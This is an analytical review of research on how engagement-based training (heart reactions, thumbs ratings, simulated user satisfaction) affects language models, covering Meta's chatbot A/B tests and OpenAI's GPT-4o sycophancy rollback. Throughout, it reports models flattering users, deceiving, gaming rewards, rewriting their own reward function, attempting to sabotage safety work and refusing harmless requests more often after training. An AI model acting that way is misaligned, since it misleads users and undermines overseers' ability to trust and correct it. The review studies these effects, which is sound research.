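Wei and colleagues introduce their courtroom experiments by noting that deceptive habits can sometimes spread to unrelated domains. They cite *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* by Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), which appeared in conference proceedings in 2026.

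Hu and colleagues mainly used two tests of dishonesty. In MASK, a model first answers a neutral question to establish what it believes, and is then put in a situation that gives it a reason to say something else, such as selling a product that is under investigation for harmful ingredients. DeceptionBench compares the model's written reasoning with its final answer. In their first experiment, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had a deception rate of 34.5% on DeceptionBench after fine-tuning on severely wrong medical answers, compared with 22.2% after correct ones. But fine-tuning on severely insecure code left the rate at 26.8%, almost the same as the original model's, and wrong mathematics had the opposite of the expected effect on one part of MASK.

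Their last experiment comes much closer to engagement training. GPT-4o-mini played users in 50 therapy scenarios, such as that of an office worker with a history of alcoholism who wants to start binge drinking again. The researchers made some users benign and others "biased", with attitudes that could lead them to reward unethical replies. Each user rated its satisfaction at the end of the conversation. The researchers collected about 20,000 conversations and trained the Llama model either on the 10,000 with the highest ratings or on those together with the 10,000 lowest as bad examples. Its deception rates afterwards were:

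| Share of biased users | Trained on high ratings only | Trained on high and low ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% | 32.2% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that 10% biased users are enough to make the model noticeably more deceptive. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 questions, on which the rise from 27.9% to 30.5% is around five answers, a difference that chance could easily produce. The higher rates with 50% and 100% biased users are more persuasive, but a company would need a very unusual set of users to match those proportions. Results on MASK give some further support, since the honesty score on one set of questions fell from 48.0 to 41.4 with 5% biased users and the second training method.

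Training a model on satisfaction ratings from therapy conversations may therefore make it somewhat less honest elsewhere. The effect looks much smaller than the effect of training directly on wrong medical answers, and it is compatible with Williams and colleagues' finding that benchmark scores were nearly unchanged after similar training.

### Cheating that spreads, and cheating that doesn't

A chatbot that flatters users to earn hearts scores well on the measure without serving the measure's purpose. Models that cheat on coding tests do the same, and researchers have asked whether such cheating leads to other misconduct.

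In the earliest of these studies, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks they could game, beginning with sycophancy and moving on to more serious cheating. A small share of the time, the models then rewrote their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do. The first stage is close to an engagement reward, because it rewards the model for telling people what they want to hear. The later stages rewarded more obvious kinds of cheating, so training on flattery alone may not explain the tampering.

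Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, fine-tuned models on simple conversations in which the assistant exploits the way its work will be scored. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. The models then cheated on new, more realistic tasks, and some also became misaligned in other ways. As in Betley's experiment, the models learned from examples, with no audience involved.

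In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used real training tasks from the AI company Anthropic. They first trained a model on documents describing ways to cheat, then rewarded it on coding tasks where cheating was possible. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues recount in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that other misbehaviour, including attempts to sabotage safety work, appeared at about the same point in training as the cheating. The timing suggests that the two have a common cause. Because the reward came from automated tests, the experiment is a realistic case of reward hacking but only loosely resembles engagement training.

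Other experiments on reward hacking have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and the sabotage of oversight but did not lead to broad misalignment. When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models, the models learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only in some runs and on some tests.

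The clearest null result comes from informal experiments with two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b. The researchers rewarded them on varied coding tasks that allowed cheating, without first giving them documents about how to cheat. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. The habit spread to some unfamiliar tasks, mostly ones that resembled the training tasks, but the models' scores stayed close to zero on tests of sabotage, faked compliance and cooperation with malicious users. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples instead, so the null result isn't simply due to immunity to misalignment.

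The variety of tasks may have taught the models many separate tricks and no general character, or the training may have been too short or too weak. Failed attempts of this kind are also less likely to be published, which would make broad spread look more common than it is.

### Good habits from health conversations

If a bad habit can spread from car advice to money-making schemes, a good one might too. In June 2026 Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI published a test of this. They wrote conversations to bring out 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, in 12 fields from law to engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. These conversations made up 5% of the data for a reinforcement learning run, and the rest was standard data. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation,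 but was trained only on standard data.

The model trained on the traits did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 other tests, in areas including deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

One of the published examples is close to the warfarin case. A user says she is stopping a benzodiazepine, a sedative, this week and wants calming films, not a doctor. The baseline model recommends films and suggests checking in with someone if she feels rough. The trained model warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and tells her to talk to a doctor or pharmacist, then recommends films in case she is already on a supervised plan. The criteria that shaped the trained model's answer have little in common with an engagement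 signal, and a user in that mood might well have preferred the baseline's answer.

In a stricter test, Jagadeesh and colleagues restricted the special 5% to health conversations and tested the model outside health. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, by 11.3 points on average across all 19. Fourteen of the gains were significant, as was one loss. Four of the results, on scales where 1 is the best score, were:

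| Test | Baseline | Trained on health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The first three differences are significant and the last is not. A training run in the other direction, on trait data with health and science removed, also improved performance on health tests.

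The most useful comparison for engagement training used the same conversations with a different reward. When the researchers rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, whereas rewarding the traits had improved seven. The content of the conversations therefore can't explain the gains, which depended on what was rewarded. Rewarding general helpfulness did little for honesty on other tasks.

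Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trained model fully or partly refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat, its refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. On a test of unhealthy emotional reliance, its score rose from 0.825 to a perfect 1.000, but its refusal rate also rose by 33 percentage points. Among requests that neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests built from real user traffic, though only by 3.6 points on average.

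The tests differ from the training conversations in subject and format, but many of them measure honesty in some form. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept this and consider it part of their hypothesis that good conduct depends on a few broad tendencies. Their own data give that hypothesis modest support, since scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.107 across OpenAI's models. The published error bars reflect variation between test samples, so they don't show how much the result would change if someone repeated the training.

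### Mixed training data

Developers rarely train a model on only one kind of bad answer, and the ordinary data they include may weaken its effect. Wang and colleagues found that broad misalignment depended on the fraction of wrong answers in the training data. When they used human-written data instead of synthetic answers, broad misalignment appeared only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

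The safe fraction of bad training data seems to differ between models. Hu and colleagues added wrong medical answers to an ordinary instruction dataset. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the ordinary data alone had a deception rate of 18.9%. The rate rose to 22.8% with 2% wrong answers and to 26.3% with 20%. The Llama model showed no clear increase until wrong answers reached 30%, when its rate went from 25.7% to 30.6%. Its rate was back down to 26.7% at 50% wrong answers, so the increase may have been noise. The models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming held up throughout, so those tests alone would not have revealed any change in deception.

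Earlier training can also affect how far a habit spreads. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their trait-trained model on bad medical advice. Its score on the general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a second model. The second model had not been through reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection as the trait training.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

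*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) describes a remedy in which the developer instructs the model to misbehave during training, then leaves the instruction out when the model is used. The model then misbehaves less than it would have if it had been trained without the instruction. MacDiarmid and colleagues used a prompt of this kind to reduce the misalignment that came with reward hacking.

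A simplified calculation suggests why telling a model to flatter the user during training might limit how far the habit spreads. Training on an example reply raises the reply's log-odds by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that reply. If the model would normally give a flattering reply a probability of 10%, then 1 − p is 0.9. If the prompt says "flatter the user" and this raises the probability to 90%, then 1 − p is only 0.1. The instruction already accounts for most of the flattery, so training builds less of it into the model's general character.

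A companion app could try the same thing by stating in its training prompts that the user wants an affectionate friend, and leaving the statement out when the user asks about medicine. But the calculation only covers training on fixed examples. An engagement reward may keep reinforcing replies that are more affectionate than any the instruction would have produced.

The researchers who worked with Kimi and GPT-OSS tried the opposite approach, forbidding a behaviour while rewarding it. They expected that a model that learned to ignore moral warnings might behave worse in general. Cheating fell briefly and then rose again, but broad misalignment still did not appear.

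### Opposite habits in two settings

Training can also teach a model to behave differently in different situations, as Williams and colleagues' therapy model did with vulnerable users and everyone else. In another informal experiment, researchers trained GPT-OSS-120b on two tasks at once, each in an opposite style. In one run, it learned to look up values in tables with its answers in bold type and to answer questions about recent news in plain type. Other runs paired hedged with confident answers. The researchers then asked for each task in the other task's style. On these easy tasks, the model was almost as accurate in the unfamiliar style, so its knowledge was not tied to the style it had learned. On chess puzzles, which are much harder, accuracy dropped when the style changed.

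In some runs, the model eventually stopped following the request to switch styles and kept using the one it had learned for that subject. This is partly good news for a company that wants warmth in companion chat and plain speech in medicine, since a model can evidently keep two habits separate. But it separates them by whichever cue distinguished them in training. A user who mentions warfarin and ibuprofen in the middle of an affectionate conversation supplies the cues for both habits, and the training doesn't establish which should take precedence.

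### Warm and persuasive styles

OpenAI proposes a rule of thumb for predicting how training will generalise: ask "What sort of person would excel at the task" and how that person would behave elsewhere. In companion chat, a person who is good at winning affection might be a loyal friend, who would speak up about the ibuprofen, or a flatterer, who would not. Small talk rarely distinguishes the two, so the rule is compatible with either.

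The outcome probably depends on what users gave hearts for. If they often rewarded pleasant falsehoods, the training partly resembles the experiments on wrong answers, and dishonesty could spread. If they rewarded only a kind tone in otherwise sound replies, Jagadeesh and colleagues' helpfulness control may be the better comparison, and it showed no sign of a broad change in either direction.

The evidence on persuasion is more direct, but the results differ. The fabrications that Wei and colleagues' courtroom training produced also appeared in other persuasion games. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), however, found that training a model to favour a company did not significantly increase how often it deceived, while training it towards honesty reduced deception. It also found that training can change how effective a model's lies are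 without changing how many it tells. The experiment was small and covered only a few open models.

None of these studies varied warmth while holding accuracy fixed, so any claim that a warm style learned in companion chat will make a model less truthful about medicine is an inference from related experiments. The largest effects come from training on wrong or harmful answers, and the experiments with simulated user satisfaction found small changes or none. A direct test could use the design of the helpfulness control. It would train two copies of a model on the same companion conversations, rewarding one for predicted hearts and the other for something unrelated to tone, and then ask both about warfarin and ibuprofen.

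## Live tests on Meta's engagement-trained chatbots

A company with a popular chatbot can test it on real users instead of simulated ones by running an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a system and compares their reactions. Meta has published results from two projects that used A/B tests. Han and colleagues trained the company's assistant, Meta AI, on heart reactions. Another Meta team built 15 successive versions of the character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, tested 11 of them on users, and published its account in March 2026.

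### Predicting hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts after comparing them with thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They compared the reactions users left on their first day with whether those users were still active in their second week. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but people who like an app from the start may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back.

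The reward model, built on an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, was trained on a million replies, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. On 5,000 later conversations, about 85% of the time it gave a higher score to a reply that had received a heart than to one that hadn't.

The researchers then tested whether the score could forecast the effect of releasing a new model. They took ten earlier models, none trained directly on hearts, and had each answer the same 10,000 prompts. The models' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart rate that Meta had measured when it A/B tested them. With only ten models, a standard 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Meta removed the numbers from the published chart, so outsiders can't tell how far off a typical forecast was.

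This is a good result under a response shift, since the replies came from ten different models, but none of those models had learned to raise this score.

### Training on hearts

The next experiment did give the policy that incentive. Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The results were:

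| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live heart rate, compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

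Each version answered about a million live prompts. At a heart rate of 0.1%, that means roughly 1,000 hearts for the first version, 1,100 for the second and 1,280 for the third. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller gain and from 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger one. These intervals assume that prompts are independent, but one user may send many, so the true uncertainty is greater. The smaller gain could therefore be due to chance, though the larger one is much less likely to be.

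The heart model's average score rose by 18% and 33%, which is within both intervals. So the score still roughly predicted live reactions after the policy had been trained to raise it, at least at these weights. The comparison is rough because hearts were a hundred times more common in the reward model's training data than in live use.

A 28% gain is also small in absolute terms, raising hearts from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the retention analysis implies that this increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. The link between hearts and retention therefore gives little reason to expect the training kept users longer.

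Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. But the helpfulness model gives Bradley-Terry scores, in which only the differences have meaning. A gap of 0.25 gives the version trained without hearts an expected win rate of about 56% against the one with the heaviest weight. For the gap of 0.07, the expected win rate is 52%. This is a modest loss, and it is based on a reward model's scores, not people's ratings.

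The rise in safety violations is more relevant to carry-over. The heart model never scored replies to the safety prompts, yet violations rose by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points. One possible cause is that the heart model sometimes penalises justified refusals, which users rarely reward, and that the policy carried a lower tendency to refuse from ordinary chat into the safety tests. Han and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that optimising for hearts leaves less room to optimise for anything else. A run with an unrelated third reward would help to distinguish these explanations. The violation rate didn't grow when the weight tripled, and the researchers give no margin of error for it.

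### Farewells and cheerfulness

In the A/B test, the types of use with the largest gains in hearts were role-play and characters, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Most hearts had already come from these kinds of conversations, so the training worked best where the prompts most resembled the data the reward was based on.

The breakdown can't show that other uses were unharmed. Answers to medical questions might have become less accurate even if they received heart reactions at the same rate. Han and colleagues found that their heart model distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual answers, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. They report helpfulness only as an overall average, without separate figures for medicine or other subjects.

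Manual reading and a sentiment classifier both showed that the trained models had become more cheerful. They also ended conversations more readily and asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart, because people tend to leave hearts as they sign off. In one published example, a returning user greets the assistant, and the high-scoring reply says it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. With the heaviest weight, the model sometimes answered several messages of gibberish in a row with a new goodbye each time, and the researchers came to use "Bye! Sending Love!" as their standard example of reward hacking.

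The extra farewells were conspicuous, but they can't have added many hearts. If they attracted hearts at twice the average rate, as the earlier ones had, a rise from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would increase the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from something else, probably the brighter tone. The researchers classify only the most heavily trained model as visibly hacking its reward, but more than half of the increase in "bye" had already appeared at the lighter weight, when the gain in hearts was about a third as large, so a developer who waits for obviously absurd conversations may notice such a habit late.

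The farewells also show how much the choice of reward signal affects behavior. Rewarding further messages would not encourage early goodbyes, and could train the policy to discourage users from leaving. Han and colleagues suggest that it might be better to reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, which would allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

### Fifteen versions of a character chatbot

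Meta's character chatbots play personas, many designed by users. The second team improved the underlying model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in cycles. In each cycle, the team collected recent conversations, asked annotators which of two replies was more engaging, and trained reward models on their choices. It then fine-tuned the model on high-scoring replies and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The team therefore trained the model mainly on annotators' opinions of what is engaging, with users' behaviour as the final test.

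After the public launch in July 2024, Meta compared each new version with the one then in use in a one-week A/B test. It reports two outcomes, breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days in the week on which a user engaged with the chatbots. Depth is the average amount of engagement, such as messages sent, per user who engaged at all. Depth can fall even if nobody engages less. For example, if 100 people send ten messages each and a new version also attracts ten people who send two each, depth drops by about 7%.

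Before each live test, the team calculated a win rate, which is how often a reward model prefers the new version's reply to the old version's reply to the same prompt. It used one reward model trained on users' conversations and another trained on internal ones, held by staff and testers. The results for the eight versions after launch were:

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
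|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Most versions increased engagement, though the gains in depth for versions 8 and 9 are within the margin of error. Some of the increase came from a new feature rather than better conversation. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and the team found that this alone added 1.7% to breadth, the version's entire gain on that measure.

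### The failure of version 12

Version 12, from November 2024, had the best win rate of the series on user traffic. The reward model preferred its replies to version 11's in 70.7% of cases. But engagement depth was 2.9% lower among users who received version 12 than among those who stayed with version 11, and engagement breadth didn't change. The reward model trained on internal traffic had preferred version 12 in only 43.7% of cases, which was a warning sign.

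Meta's explanation is that reinforcement learning over-optimised the policy, pushing it towards replies that the reward model could no longer score reliably. If that is right, version 12 is an example of over-optimisation in a commercial product with real users.

The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the contrast between the numbers makes it seem. The loss has a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points, so it may have been as small as 0.2%. Version 12 was also compared with version 11, which had just raised depth by 18.2%, so version 12 was probably still more engaging than version 10. It is also unclear what users disliked. The team mentions excessive emojis, but its table shows emojis in 16.7% of version 12's replies, compared with 15.9% for version 11 and 27.8% for version 1.

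After this failure, Meta adopted a rule that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. It reports that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit and that engagement recovered. However, version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and the largest gain in breadth of all eight versions. Version 11 had also exceeded 65% and done very well. A fixed 65% limit would have blocked versions 11 and 14 as well as version 12.

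Version 12 had the largest gap between the two reward models, at 27 points. The next largest, for version 14, was about 11. Disagreement between reward models is a reasonable warning sign in general, but version 12 was the only failure in eight releases, so anything peculiar to it will look like the cause.

### Reward models on the next month's data

The team retrained its reward models as new comparisons arrived, then tested each one on later batches. Some of the comparisons were static, with annotators judging replies to a fixed conversation. In the interactive ones, annotators talked to the chatbot themselves and chose between two replies at each turn. The accuracies were:

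| Data up to (2024) | Static: newest batch in training | Static: later batches | Interactive: newest batch in training | Interactive: later batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 55.8–57.5% | 60.8% | 50.0–51.3% |
| 18 October | 72.1% | 55.5–55.7% | 64.4% | 51.0–52.1% |
| 18 November | 72.5% | 61.9% | 62.8% | 54.6% |

The reward models were little better than chance at interactive comparisons on conversations collected a month or so later for the same product. Annotators often disagree about what is engaging, which limits any model's accuracy. In a separate test with three annotators per pair, training raised accuracy from about 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but hardly changed it when the test used the choice of one annotator picked at random. This disagreement doesn't explain the drop on later batches, because the later labels did contain patterns a model could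 learn. The September model scored 51.3% on the interactive comparisons from December, while a model whose training included that batch scored 66.9%.

Accuracy also didn't decline gradually. The September model scored 57.2% on static comparisons from October, 55.8% on those from November and 57.5% on those from December. If users' or annotators' tastes had drifted steadily, accuracy should have fallen each month. Meta says it kept its instructions to annotators largely unchanged, which makes a preference shift less likely. It seems more plausible that each batch had its own mix of topics and its own pairs of chatbot versions, so both prompts and responses shifted. The high accuracy on familiar batches may also partly reflect details specific to those batches.

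Such differences affected user engagement in an A/B test. The team trained two copies of the same model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. The copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher engagement breadth.

Moving from companion chat to medicine is a much bigger change than moving between batches a month apart, but the reward model would not necessarily be less accurate there. Choosing between two friendly replies from similar models may be harder than choosing between sympathy and a warning about bleeding. The monthly results do show that a reward model can lose most of its accuracy without any obvious change in how people use the product.

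### What thumbs-up and further messages record

The character team also built models to predict whether a user would press thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, these models' predictions largely matched the annotators' reward model on which chatbot version was better. The team still decided not to use the models as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, partly because of version 12 and partly because it had found several biases in the reactions.

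Users often ignore a clarifying question and press thumbs-up on the answer that follows it. A model trained on these reactions therefore scores a long answer higher than a clarifying question. In the warfarin example, it might score a reply lower for asking what dose the user takes, even if a pharmacist would ask too.

Users also tend to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. The reward model then learns to score flattery highly, a problem the team compares to ChatGPT's sycophancy in 2025. Much the same bias led Meta AI to say "bye". People who are pleased with an earlier reply may also react to a later one, so the reward model learns to score a reply by signs of satisfaction in the preceding turns instead of by the reply itself.

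The remaining bias comes from differences between types of conversation. Suppose that thumbs-up make up 80% of the reactions in romantic role-play and 40% in image generation, and that the training data contain equally many reactions from each. A model that ignores the reply and outputs 0.8 for all role-play and 0.4 for all images will score a random positive example above a random negative one 71% of the time, counting ties as half. But it will give two replies to the same message equal scores, so it can't tell which is better. The team found that its reward models could take this kind of shortcut, scoring the type of conversation instead of the quality of the reply.

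The same shortcut may partly explain the 85% accuracy of Han and colleagues' heart model, because hearts are also concentrated in certain uses. It can't explain the heart model's 0.95 correlation with the A/B tests, since all ten models in those tests answered the same prompts. To check whether a reward model can learn to rank replies from single reactions, the researchers took a public set of paired comparisons and kept one reply from each pair at random. Accuracy fell by only 3%. But unlike live reactions, this random selection made positive and negative labels equally likely for every prompt, so the type of conversation gave no clue to the label.

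These difficulties also arise outside Meta's apps. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi study two collections of chat logs and describe user feedback as a noisy learning signal.

A scoring bias can change the training data as well. The character team tried to target the chatbot's weaknesses by selecting prompts on which its replies had low average scores. Long conversations received lower scores regardless of quality, so role-play and romantic prompts ended up about four times as common as they should have been. The team now selects prompts on which several replies receive widely different scores.

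### Emojis, Hindi and stock phrases

Hiding a feature from the reward model doesn't always stop the policy from learning it. In one experiment, the team deleted every emoji before the reward model scored a reply, so it couldn't reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

Meta attributes the rise to the conversations used as prompts. Language models tend to imitate the style of earlier turns, and if those turns contain emojis, training can strengthen the imitation. The team therefore cleans the prompts as well as correcting the reward model. But the reward model's input still included the words around the deleted emojis. If it scored excited replies higher, and the policy usually put emojis in excited replies, emoji use would rise even if the earlier turns had none. Repeating the experiment with emoji-free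 prompts would show how much each effect contributes.

The chatbot often answered in English when users wrote in Hindi, or added English translations that nobody had requested. The team found that its reward model wrongly favoured English replies to Hindi prompts, so it collected new comparisons to correct this and also fine-tuned the policy on examples from live failures. On a set of difficult cases, wrong-language replies fell from 75% to 1.5% and unrequested translations from 64.4% to 1.1%. Because the team corrected both models, the result doesn't show how much of the problem came from each. The problem seems to have persisted, since on a separate measure the reply's language matched the user's Hindi only 86% of the time in version 15, up from 62% in version 13.

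The chatbot also began to overuse certain phrases. At one stage, "OMG" appeared in 4.1% of its replies, "LOL" in 3.3% and "mind blown" in 3.2%. The team wrote a program to remove such phrases from the fine-tuning data and the reinforcement-learning prompts, which reduced their use in live conversations by 60%. Phrases like these are easy to count once someone has noticed them, but a tendency to agree with users would be much harder to find this way if the wording varied.

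### Benchmark losses before the launch

Version 7, the last before the public launch, did worse than Meta's standard Llama 3 model of the same size on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Version 14 had been through several further cycles with live users:

| Test | Standard Llama 3 70B | Version 7 | Version 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0% | 50.5% | 58.7% |
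| MBPP (basic programming) | 86.0% | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 83.6% | 79.5% | 84.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 46.7% | 39.3% | 44.2% |

The losses in version 7 are hard to attribute to engagement training with live users, because most of that training had not yet happened. Until then, Meta had run only small live tests, on versions 2 to 4, and had relied mainly on offline evaluation. Version 7's fine-tuning also differed from the standard model's in many ways, including its mixture of chat, safety and general data, and any of these differences could have reduced the scores.

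After launch, results in mathematics and general knowledge improved, while those in programming became much worse. The team was also changing the training data and methods, so these shifts can't be attributed to live engagement training either. Isolating its effect would require training two copies of the same version, one with the engagement reward and one without, as in Han and colleagues' three-way comparison.

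### Unpublished numbers and missing tests

Both projects rely on private data, and other researchers can't rerun the A/B tests. The character team reports only relative changes in breadth and depth, so an 8.8% gain could mean many extra users or few. The team's text and tables don't always match. In the text, wrongful refusals in user traffic fall from over 20% to under 5%, but in the table they fall from 48.8% in version 9 to 20.4% in version 15. A one-week test is also too short to show whether people grow tired of a style or come to depend on it.

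The team's published tests are of limited use for detecting harm. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from 47% in version 1 to 63% in version 8, which the team counts as an improvement, but sympathy and flattery would both raise that figure. The team also tracked preachy replies, violated instructions and unnecessary refusals. Neither its published results nor those of Han and colleagues include a test of whether the chatbot deceives users, presses them to stay or exploits their weaknesses. Williams and colleagues showed that training on simulated approval can produce such behaviour towards a small minority of users, so average engagement and average safety scores can't rule it out.

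Meta AI has since moved to a newer family of models, and the company now publishes longer evaluations. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) includes tests of honesty and sycophancy and covers social engineering as a cybersecurity risk. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) covers the same three subjects. Neither has a section on whether the assistant manipulates its users.

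## What developers found afterwards in production traffic

Pre-release tests cover only the habits someone has thought to look for. Others appear in production traffic, the conversations people have with the released product. The developer can search this traffic and trace a habit back to its training data. Outsiders usually can't, so they depend on what the developer chooses to publish.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

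In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

An update of this kind combines many small changes to training, which OpenAI often tests separately before merging them. This one included fresher data, changes to the use of memory, and an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the user feedback probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

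A calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless one at a time can have this effect together. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply 1 point below a frank one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points in favour of flattery. One change leaves the flattering reply 0.6 points behind and two leave it 0.2 behind, but all three put it 0.2 ahead. If the starting model flatters 10% of the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy flatters in 0.03% of its replies with one change, 1.5% with two and 45% with three, so testing each change separately would have shown nothing wrong.

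OpenAI's offline tests of the merged model generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

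The A/B test was a poor check on flattery because its measures included thumbs ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. A model that earned them by flattering people would do well in both training and the test. Meta's character team, which later found that thumbs-up data favour flattery, faced a similar difficulty.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took a day. OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

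OpenAI could compare the two versions directly, which makes it likely that the update as a whole caused the change. The evidence for the thumbs signal's role is much weaker, because OpenAI reports no comparison with a version that lacked the signal and calls its explanation an "early assessment". It also gives no rates of sycophancy before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

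Some of the trouble also predates the late April update. A New York Times article, reprinted in The Star as *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March. The senders believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

Distribution shift may have played a part. OpenAI says that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. The prompts had shifted, and the tests did not adequately reflect the change. But the thumbs signal may have predicted users' reactions quite accurately, even in conversations about personal problems. If so, the reward model did not misjudge unfamiliar text, and more thumbs data from such conversations would not have fixed the problem.

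### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI found much better evidence about the cause of a sillier habit, ChatGPT's growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users found GPT-5.1 overfamiliar after its launch in November 2025, so OpenAI checked the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

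A few months later, GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, and OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The other third of the mentions appeared in responses without the Nerdy personality.

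The prompt alone might have encouraged goblins, so OpenAI also examined the training. It took replies the model wrote during reinforcement learning and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other replies to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward for a Nerdy style tended to score the replies with those words higher. Because each comparison was within one task, the result can't come from tasks that happen to invite both goblins and high scores.

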